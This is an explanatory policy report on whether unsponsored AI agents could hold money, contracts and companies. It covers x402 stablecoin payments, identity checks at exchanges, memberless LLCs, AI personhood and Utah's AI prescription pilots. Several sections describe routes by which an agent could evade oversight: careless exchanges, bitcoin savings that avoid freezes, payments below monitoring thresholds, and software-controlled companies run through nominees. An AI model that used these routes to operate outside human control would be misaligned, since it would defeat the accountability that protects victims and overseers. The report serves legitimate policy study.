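Bitcoin's price changes too much to be convenient for shopping, so software mostly pays with stablecoins, tokens that their issuers aim to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Agents most often spend them through x402, a protocol that the exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. The protocol is named after "402 Payment Required", a rarely used web error code from the 1990s.

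With x402, an agent asks a server for a search result, for example, and the server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorization to transfer that amount. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization, records the payment on the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The server then delivers the result. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the web messages aren't recorded on the blockchain, where the payment looks like any other authorized transfer of USDC, the stablecoin x402 normally uses.

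The seller doesn't need to open an account for the buyer. Agents use x402 mostly to pay for answers from AI models, followed by data and searches, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a summary of a report by the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis. One answer might cost two cents. Dune, which sells blockchain data, lets agents pay for each query without a Dune account, and Alchemy sells computing credits in a similar way. An agent could therefore use coins to buy the model calls that keep it running.

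Agents have fewer sellers to choose from than the number of listings suggests. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 resources that agents could pay for on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that these listings led to only 811 payment addresses, and that two sources had produced 77% of them. Only 249 of the addresses had ever earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 replied with a working request for payment.

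Cryptocurrency also covers only the payment, so domain holders and phone customers still face the usual checks. Freelancers can accept it from a stranger without asking for a name, but a freelance platform may have its own checks. Such private deals wouldn't be identifiable in Ling and colleagues' data, because the ledger records only an address and an amount.

### How much agents really spend

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by September 2026. The count is weak evidence of a busy machine economy, because the facilitator covers the gas, so anyone can produce millions of payments. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all 136.7 million payments in their study cost about $355,600, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

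The researchers traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the recipients sent the money, to find out how many of those payments were real purchases. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. The researchers don't call these fake, because some could be the bookkeeping of a platform that holds money for real customers. Only the remaining 15% went to someone outside the payer's group.

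In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to find out how many of the buyers were agents. The looser of two tests counted a payer as an agent if its payments were small and varied in size. The stricter test also required months of activity and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller.

| Study | All x402 payments | After removing circular or suspicious ones | Narrowest estimate |
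|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues: Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million | $188,000 that demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue |
| Hodge: three blockchains, from May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million | $150,000 to $1.9 million that looks like spending by agents |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable, because Ling and colleagues looked for real sellers while Hodge looked for agents among the buyers. Hodge's figure may be too low, since an agent that keeps buying one service at one price would fail both tests. Still, both studies suggest that agents buying from independent sellers make up only a small part of the headline total.

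Totals for stablecoins in general are even less useful here. *Agentic Payments & Settlement*, published by Nevermined, which sells payment tools for agents, gives a yearly volume of $46 trillion, or $9 trillion without automated trading. Neither figure measures agents' purchases, since the first includes trading bots and the filter used for the second could easily remove agents too.

### Where someone may ask for a name

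To get ordinary money, an agent has to find someone who will exchange its coins. In the US, exchanges can fall under the rules for money transmitters, which are less strict than those for banks. According to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026), such firms must have procedures to verify their customers' identity. They must also collect identifying details for transfers of more than $3,000.

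The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asks countries to make exchanges and similar firms identify their customers. Its standards don't cover two people who send each other coins directly. The US Treasury has described criminals using these direct transfers, as well as exchanges in foreign countries with weak rules or none. An agent with no sponsor could also look for a careless exchange, just as it can look for a careless hosting company.

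American regulators have also abandoned an attempt to narrow the gap. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* describes a 2020 FinCEN proposal to make banks and money services businesses report certain transactions with privately held wallets and verify the customers involved. The law firm reported the proposal's withdrawal in August 2024, but according to Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, FinCEN formally dropped it in October 2026, along with a planned rule on mixers, services that blend many users' coins to hide where they came from.

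Cryptocurrency is easier to trace than cash because the ledger is public. In June 2025, US prosecutors asked a court for more than $225 million in stablecoins, alleging that the addresses holding them belonged to a laundering network that had made hundreds of thousands of transactions. Tracing links one address to another, but investigators usually need an exchange's customer records to get a name. If an agent had no sponsor, the trail might end at a wallet that no person controls.

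Automatic monitoring may also miss agents. Hodge notes that they make payments far more often than people do, but in amounts normally too small to trigger a check. A thousand two-cent payments add up to $20, well below a threshold of $3,000.

### Freezing an address without knowing who owns it

Some companies that issue stablecoins can freeze coins without knowing who owns them. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, explains that some issuers can bar an address from using their coin. The owner still has the private key but can no longer move the coins. Some issuers can also destroy the coins and issue replacements to another address, for example to repay a fraud victim.

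Hodge found that 99.6% of the money paid through x402 was in USDC, so one company, its issuer Circle, could stop nearly all of it. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this, so an agent could avoid the risk by keeping its savings in bitcoin, if it could tolerate the price changes and convert some whenever a seller wanted USDC.

The GENIUS Act, which the US passed in July 2025, will require the issuers it covers to be able to seize, freeze or destroy coins when lawfully ordered to. They will also have to hold reserves behind their coins and follow the money laundering laws that apply to financial institutions.

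The Act and the rules proposed under it treat an issuer's own customers differently from people who get the coins elsewhere. Most users are in the second group, because issuers currently deal mainly with exchanges and other large firms. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the proposal in the Federal Register divide the duties like this:

| Issuer's duty | Own customers | People who got the coins elsewhere |
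|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious transactions | Yes | No |
| Be able to block and freeze coins, and obey lawful orders | Yes | Yes |
| Block transactions that violate sanctions | Yes | Yes |

According to *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026), regulators considered requiring stablecoin issuers to identify everyone who holds their coins, but provisionally rejected this "global" duty as unfeasible. An agent that earned USDC from a customer would therefore never have to identify itself to Circle, which issues USDC, though Circle could freeze the agent's address.

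These rules are not yet in force. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the Act and the main banking regulator's rule, which covers matters such as reserves and redemption, take effect on January 18, 2027. Separate rules cover money laundering and sanctions. Troutman Pepper (2026) expects the final rule on identifying customers in 2027, after which issuers would have 12 months to comply. In August, the Treasury also proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*).

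Like other monitoring, freezing funds works only after somebody has noticed a problem. It could take money away from an agent that had caused visible harm, but probably not from one that quietly paid for its own server.

### Who controls an agent's money?

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, became famous in 2024 when the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet, so the bot could not spend any of the money without his cooperation.

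The wallets in Ling and colleagues' study are a better guide to how automated payments work at scale, although the ledger can't show whether an AI model chose any of the payments. In one group, a single funder put in $10,000 in USDC and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets looked like independent customers, but they made 31.6 million payments to one central address, which sent 98% of what it received back to the funder.

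In another case, three wallets made 27 million payments in November 2025, almost all to themselves. All three stopped within the same two seconds, which suggests that one operator switched them off. Their first funds came from the exchanges Binance and Gate. If the exchanges had checked their customers' identities, they could probably name the operator.

Spore.fun's agents come closer to financial independence because they hold their own wallets, but an agent can't spend from its wallet if the person who runs its server turns the server off.

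### Does the identity check only move?

An AI agent can hold and spend cryptocurrency without a bank, so some people see it as a way around identity checks. The usual reply is that these checks still apply when coins are exchanged for ordinary money. This is a good reply if a person bought the agent's coins on an exchange or if the agent will eventually exchange them for dollars in a bank.

Identity checks at exchanges limit an agent less if it earns and spends coins directly. Suppose a customer buys $50 of USDC on an exchange and uses it to pay an agent for a translation. The agent spends the USDC on hosting, and the hosting company sells it on another exchange. The first exchange has identified the customer and the second has identified the hosting company, but nobody has identified the agent or anyone responsible for it.

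So far, a lack of money and of things to buy seems to limit such agents more than identity checks do. Hodge estimates that agents spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. If a server cost $100 a month, the whole amount would pay for 50 to 110 servers. Agents can also send coins without x402, so their total spending could be much higher, but nobody has shown that it is.

Researchers could settle much of this by following a few hundred wallets for a year, after confirming that an agent controlled each one. They could measure how much money came from, and went to, people or companies that never asked who was behind the agent. They would need to exclude money from sponsors and payments between linked wallets. Measuring how much of the spending never involved a regulated firm would be less useful and slightly misleading, because even a direct payment in USDC relies on a regulated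 issuer.

They should also record how many agents covered their full running costs this way and how many were still operating six months after their original funder stopped paying. If a substantial number survived, cryptocurrency would work as a substitute for a bank account, at least for an agent with modest needs. If nearly all of them ran out of money or had to ask a person to use an exchange for them, identity checks at exchanges would still be limiting agents. For any agent that caused harm, they should record how long after the first complaint the issuer froze its coins, to show whether issuers can act before the money is gone.

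## Must a person stand behind a contract, an account or a company?

An agent with its own coins can pay a seller, but it can't sue if the seller delivers nothing. American courts hear claims from people and from legal persons such as companies, and software is neither. How much this matters depends on whether the agent needs a contract, an account or a company. Software can already make a contract that no human reads, but an account usually requires a customer whom the provider can bill. Some law professors think software could run a company that has no human owners.

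### Contracts that no human reads

Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for deals made by computer. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, including both online shops' ordering systems and AI models. Section 14 of the Massachusetts version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing it will complete the order.

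Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the state law applies only to parties that have agreed to deal electronically. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents anyone from escaping a contract merely because an electronic agent helped form it. But the agent's action must be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and that person can be a company.

Under these laws, a contract therefore still needs a party, even if no human reads it. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, cites a standard summary of American agency law that treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A person whose program malfunctions is in the same position as someone whose other equipment malfunctions. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, holding Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer about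 fares from its website's chatbot, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot itself was responsible.

It is less clear what should happen when an agent does something its user never expected. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The text covers contracts made with AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). Under its rules, the parties can agree in advance who an automated system's actions will be attributed to. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

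The Model Law also limits when the other party can rely on an agent's unexpected action. Suppose a buyer asks an agent for ten chairs and it orders ten thousand. The seller can't rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, but it would give buyers some protection without requiring them to read every order.

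None of these rules supplies a responsible party when an agent has no sponsor. If such an agent takes payment for a translation and never delivers it, the customer has a claim only if some person or company is responsible. Bayern suggests that the agent's designer, or anyone who kept a dangerous system running, might be liable for negligence. Courts don't now let people sue the software itself, but he sees no reason why they shouldn't if they could enforce the judgment, for example by seizing the software's private keys.

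### An account needs a customer

Unlike a purchase, which can be over in a second, an account creates obligations that may last for years. A hosting company can protect itself from unpaid bills by charging in advance, but it also needs someone to hold responsible if a customer uses the server to attack other people, because an attack from a server that costs $20 a month can do far more than $20 worth of damage.

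The customer can be a company. Even an ordinary small company may have little money for a provider to collect, and its owners normally don't have to pay its debts. A cautious provider can ask one of the owners for a personal guarantee, which a company without human owners couldn't offer. But many providers never ask who owns their business customers. Banks generally have to find out more about theirs, so a company would help an agent much more with hosting than with banking.

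### A company with no members

The usual proposal involves a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form. Its owners are called members, and they set most of its internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how one might end up under the control of software:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
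2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the company is, and the program decides what the company buys, signs and sues over.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Under a model LLC law that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, because the law lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change and this one isn't on the list. A founder could therefore write an agreement that lets the company continue indefinitely without a member.

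Bayern also offers two ways to avoid the problem. The founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and resign from both. Each company would then have a member, but not a human one. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote no. At most 980 would then vote yes, so the members could never overrule the software.

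Such a company would need only one state to accept it, because American courts generally decide questions about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

### The warning about algorithmic entities

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls companies controlled by software, with no human in charge, a threat to humanity. He expects them to do best in crime, because the police can't jail software. A company would also give the software an identity to trade under, so customers might never learn that no person was in charge.

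LoPucki doubts that governments would stop this, since many earn money by registering companies and compete to offer the fewest restrictions. Company fees and taxes supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. He thinks prevention would require four changes: direct regulation of how developers program advanced AI, a ban on companies controlled by software, disclosure of every company's real owners, and a way to trace money as it moves across borders.

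LoPucki also tested part of the idea. Corporations normally need a board of directors made up of humans, but Delaware lets a corporation's founding document make other arrangements. He registered BA 230 Corporation with a document that gave it no board and made another company, BA 230 LLC, its manager. Delaware accepted the document and later accepted an annual report that named no director. In August 2017, the state still listed the corporation as in good standing.

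This shows that a registry might not require a human director. It is weak evidence that a company run by software would survive a legal challenge, because a registry can accept a document that a court would later reject. This corporation also had a human behind it, LoPucki.

### Would courts let it last?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has made the most detailed case against the memberless company, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) and earlier blog posts. His main argument is that the LLC statutes assume there are members. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject a permanent memberless company as an absurd result that no legislature intended.

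Bayern replies that a definition can't override the rules that follow it, and that New York's own statute describes situations where a company continues without members. Virginia lets people create an LLC without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Even if a company had to dissolve, it would first have to settle its affairs. That can take years, during which the company can still sue and hold property.

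To answer the charge that a robot-controlled company is absurd, Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company that owns it. If a court declared the company invalid, it would have to decide who gets the house, and it isn't obvious what right the neighbours would have to sue.

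Bayern seems to have the better reading of the statutes, at least for two companies that own each other. LoPucki calls the simpler version questionable but thinks this one works. The house is a convenient example, though, because nobody in it has lost anything. The first real case could easily involve a fraud victim or an unpaid supplier, which would give a judge a good reason to look for a responsible person. Bayern accepts that a state could still regulate, sue or dissolve the company, and that legislatures could change the statutes.

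No court appears to have ruled on an LLC set up in this way, so neither side can point to a decision.

### What it takes to register a company

The requirements differ a great deal between places. LoPucki sets out Delaware's in detail, and the UK's are much stricter.

| Requirement | Delaware corporation | UK private company |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Any person or organisation | Any person or organisation |
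| Local address | A registered office, and an agent to receive legal papers | A registered office |
| Human director | Yes, unless the founding document provides otherwise | At least one |
| Other named human | A contact, whose details go to the registered agent rather than the state | Anyone with significant control, such as more than 25% of the shares |
| Proof of identity for the registry | None | Required for directors and people with significant control |

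The UK began requiring these identity checks for new companies in November 2025. India is stricter about directors, since every director must be an individual. But a founder who wants to avoid these rules can form the company in Delaware and still do business elsewhere.

For a few years, the US seemed likely to close part of this gap. In 2018 LoPucki cited an estimate that an earlier ownership bill had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury's FinCEN who their beneficial owners were, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company, even through other companies.

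The Treasury's FinCEN has since exempted American companies from reporting their owners, provisionally in March 2025 and then permanently in a rule that took effect on August 14, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already supplied. Some companies formed abroad must still report their foreign owners if they register to do business in a US state.

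Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that the exemption for American companies may not last. The Act is still law, so a later administration could write a different rule. For now, someone who forms a Delaware company doesn't have to name its real owner to either the state or FinCEN.

### Organisations run by code

Some organisations already leave many of their decisions to software. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, holders of digital tokens vote on proposals. A program on a blockchain, called a smart contract, carries out the result, for example by sending money. Vermont, Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah have passed laws that let such organisations register. Bayern (2019) counts Vermont's law, which lets an LLC use a blockchain for its governance, as a sign that companies run by software are already arriving.

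These laws were not written for a company that nobody controls. Wyoming, for instance, requires that an organisation's code can be updated, and dissolves an organisation that has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year. But an active AI agent might satisfy both rules. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, a forum post, asks what would happen if AI systems held tokens carrying most of the votes, and whether they could elect another AI as a director. It describes AI systems that hold these tokens as having "legal personality by proxy".

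Courts have applied existing law to unregistered DAOs. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO, which had run an illegal trading platform, to pay a penalty of about $644,000. The next year, another judge in the same district let a claim proceed that Lido DAO was an ordinary partnership, which could make some of its large investors personally liable. Leaving an organisation unregistered may therefore expose the humans behind it to more liability. Both organisations had human token holders, so neither case shows how a court would treat an organisation without any.

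### Should AI be a legal person?

Bayern's method uses a company's legal personality. Giving AI systems their own would be simpler but more radical, and some states have already ruled it out. Paul, Weiss' *The Personhood Predicament* counts three enacted laws that clearly prohibit it, including Idaho's, which passed in 2022. Utah followed in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay in the California Law Review, connects the Idaho and Utah laws with a view that ties personhood to human genetics. The essay criticises that view as too limited and concludes that today's AI doesn't qualify for personhood, but that a future system might if it had morally relevant interests or if recognising it would benefit society.

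A more practical reason for a ban is to stop developers from blaming their software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would keep liability with the people who build or use an AI system. It would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager. These restrictions would affect Bayern's company more directly than a plain ban on AI personhood, since the legal person in his proposal is the company.

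Several scholars think limited personhood would be useful:

- Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues that AI systems can cause harm that the law can't satisfactorily attribute to a developer, operator or user. Limited personhood would be a tool for closing this gap, and lawmakers wouldn't first have to decide whether AI is conscious.
- Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, looks ahead to AI with self-awareness and agency. The law could then let it serve as a director, member or manager in its own right, so nobody would have to place it inside a company as property.
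- Reyes (2021) thinks debates about AI and about companies run by code should learn from each other, because both ask when an artificial person would be useful to human beings.

The former judge Katherine Forrest adds that US law has never had a single definition of a person, so extending the category would be less strange than it sounds.

Personhood would help the victims Brensing has in mind only if the AI had money or insurance. If personhood protected the developer from lawsuits, a victim who won $1 million from an AI that owned $300 would be worse off than one who could sue the developer. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring insurance or keeping the developer liable, but a person or company would then still stand behind the AI.

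### A human in name only

Registries that require a human usually ask for a name, which can be a nominee's. LoPucki describes nominees as people who appear on the forms as directors or shareholders but follow someone else's instructions. Software that controlled a company's voting shares could appoint human directors, tell them what to do and replace any who refused. A director who simply obeyed would be breaking the law, because directors must act in what they believe are the company's best interests, but LoPucki notes that controlling shareholders commonly dominate directors.

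One way to tell a nominee from someone in charge is to ask whether that person could stop the software at short notice. A founder who stays on as the only member usually could, because the founder can rewrite the operating agreement and take the company's money. The same kind of form might also name a member who could not stop the software without the agreement of 989 other people.

Firms that form companies for a fee have often failed to check even a customer's name. LoPucki reports that researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% required no identity documents. The study is more than a decade old, so some of these firms may be stricter now.

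Nominees are less reliable once someone investigates. According to LoPucki, investigators find that people who front for criminals usually confess when the police confront them. International standards define a beneficial owner as a human being, so a company that software really controlled would have to either admit that it had no beneficial owner or name one falsely.

A lawsuit could establish whether a company needs any humans. Suppose a memberless LLC sues a customer who hasn't paid, and the customer argues that the company no longer exists. If the highest court of the state that registered the company let the claim proceed, software could run a company there without even a nominee, a person who lends their name to it. If the court held that the company had to dissolve, founders would have to use nominees or two companies that own each other.

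A second case would have to involve a nominee who had no power over the software. If a court enforced the company's contracts and did not hold the nominee responsible for its conduct, a name on the form would be enough. If it enforced the contracts but made the nominee pay for failing to supervise the software, an agent could still get a company this way, but far fewer people would agree to be nominees.

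A registry could settle the matter sooner for its own companies. A founder could state in the application that software will make every decision and that the named director can't overrule it. If the registry knowingly accepted the company and kept it in good standing, a director in name only would be enough for registration there. The UK's new identity checks don't settle the matter because they confirm that a director is a real person without testing whether the director decides anything.

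## Signatures that only a licensed person may give

A company run by software would still need licensed people for some of its paperwork. American federal courts let companies appear only through a licensed lawyer, so a company with no members would have to hire one before suing a customer there. To put up a large building, it would usually need a licensed engineer to seal the drawings.

A licensed signature, like other accountability-based barriers, gives the authorities and any victims someone to pursue. It also lets people who can't judge the work themselves see that a qualified person took responsibility for it. Professions differ greatly in how much of the work the signer must do, which largely determines how much software can take over.

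### What four signatures certify

An engineer's seal has the strictest requirements. In Texas, it assures the user that the named engineer performed or directly supervised the work, and engineers may not seal designs produced without their supervision. California requires engineers to be in "responsible charge", which it defines as independent control and direction of the work, using their own skill and judgment. Under the statute, the phrase "does not refer to the concept of financial liability", so an engineer who seals a design without directing the work breaks the rule even if the design is well insured.

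Engineers can use AI under these rules, but it is less clear whether someone who only reviews a finished AI design has directed it. Florida's more permissive rule lets the engineer in charge approve decisions that others propose, provided that the engineer reviews them and considers alternatives before anyone carries them out.

Engineers can lose their licences over drawings they seal. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer whose seal was on the drawings and the project engineer who worked under him. They argued that, by custom, the steel fabricator designed the connection that failed, but a state appeals court upheld the discipline in 1988.

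Prescription rules are clearer about who must sign than about what the signer must do. US federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and the states decide who qualifies. For controlled substances such as opioids, the prescriber must also act for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of practice. An assistant may prepare the prescription, but the prescriber who signs it is responsible and can go to prison for knowingly breaking these rules.

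Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have support and its factual claims have evidence or are likely to. The lawyer doesn't need to have written or supervised the filing. Judges can fine lawyers who sign without a reasonable inquiry, and must normally hold their firms jointly responsible. People without lawyers sign for themselves, so an individual can file papers that an AI wrote without involving a lawyer, but a company can't.

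Notaries certify the least about a document's contents. A notary typically confirms who signed and that they acknowledged the signature. Most US states now allow this by video. Under a widely used model law, a notary who doesn't know the signer can rely on a witness's oath or on two different kinds of identity check, such as examining an ID card and asking questions drawn from the signer's records. The notary must also record the session. An impostor could perhaps use a convincing fake video to pose as the signer, as in a bank's remote check, but the law still requires a human notary on the call.

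### Why companies in the EU have seals

The EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, defines a signatory as a natural person (a human being). A company or other legal person can instead create an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from.

Electronic signatures and electronic seals rely on similar cryptography, but the EU's eIDAS regulation gives them different legal effects. The highest grade of signature is equivalent to a handwritten one, while the highest grade of seal creates a presumption that the document came from the named company and hasn't been altered. A person can sign to express agreement, whereas a seal is mainly evidence of a document's origin. The regulation requires an advanced signature to be under the signatory's "sole control", but a seal only has to be under its creator's control, so a company can let a server seal 10,000 invoices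 overnight.

An agent working for a company could apply the company's seal repeatedly, but if the law required a signature, one of the company's representatives would have to sign. An agent with no sponsor could not get a qualified certificate for a seal or a signature, because the issuer must verify the identity of a person or a company.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began the most direct American test of whether the requirement for a professional's sign-off can be relaxed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country that lets an AI system legally take part in deciding whether to renew a prescription.

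The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, a database of prescription records, for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor.

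Doctronic's AI refill system in Utah can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its list of 191 drugs also leaves out injectables, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has since removed two drugs from the list, butalbital and flecainide.

In two later pilots, doctors also check every prescription at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. Legion Health's pilot covers psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce set numerical targets for it. Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting its system issue new prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

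| Pilot | What the AI may prescribe | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterwards | Long-term checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of common drugs | First 250 patients in the original agreement | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | A monthly random sample |
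| Nolla | New prescriptions and refills of acne creams and gels for adults | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily | A weekly sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a slightly different schedule for Nolla, in which two doctors approve each early prescription and reviews are less frequent later. It also explains that Utah made Doctronic's first phase harder to finish by requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions by itself before the office will consider moving it to the next phase.

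### What the results show so far

In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor then looked at those cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations.

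The 91% figure is a better guide to what would happen without a reviewer. At that rate, in about 6.5% of all requests, the system would have renewed a prescription when the first doctor wanted to know more. For the 97% figure, a case counted as a success if either doctor approved, so adding a second doctor could only raise the rate. Both rates would fall short of Legion's 98% target, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may measure agreement differently.

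The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals unnecessary, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review.

These figures don't measure patients' health. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor was approving every renewal.

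### Whose licence is at risk?

In Utah, every prescription still goes out under a human physician's licence, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The company must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own money instead, and patients can sue as usual.

The Doctronic agreement removes one of the usual risks of signing. Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a provider whose only role is to be the named prescriber for the AI's renewals and who has no direct contact with patients or other providers. A patient could still sue that provider. The division's promise is hard to reconcile with the office's assurance that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

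The promise probably matters little while doctors review every case, because a reviewer does more than supply a name, but it would matter much more in the later phases. California's rule for engineers requires personal direction regardless of insurance, whereas Utah's agreement keeps the financial liability and relaxes the requirement for personal involvement. TechTarget reports that the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients.

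In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

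The board described what should happen at each refill, but Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. If so, the AI's questions might be more thorough than the step they replace. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made a similar comparison. It considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, given the information that American clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

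A state can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether only licensed humans may prescribe. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening, and a new administration could change that.

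### Other rules are moving in both directions

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system can draft letters and court documents, but it needs the client's approval for each step and may not suggest case law, because AI models are prone to making it up. The AI can do most of the drafting, but the regulator holds named solicitors responsible for everything it produces and can discipline them. The firm must also have the usual professional insurance.

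The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would go much further by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Instead of a prescriber's licence, the system would need the state's authorisation to prescribe and the FDA's approval or clearance. The bill contains no rule on who pays if a patient is harmed. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

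Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Texas, Arizona and Delaware already have state programmes for testing products under relaxed rules.

In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions by itself, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada also restricted AI mental health care that year. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care.

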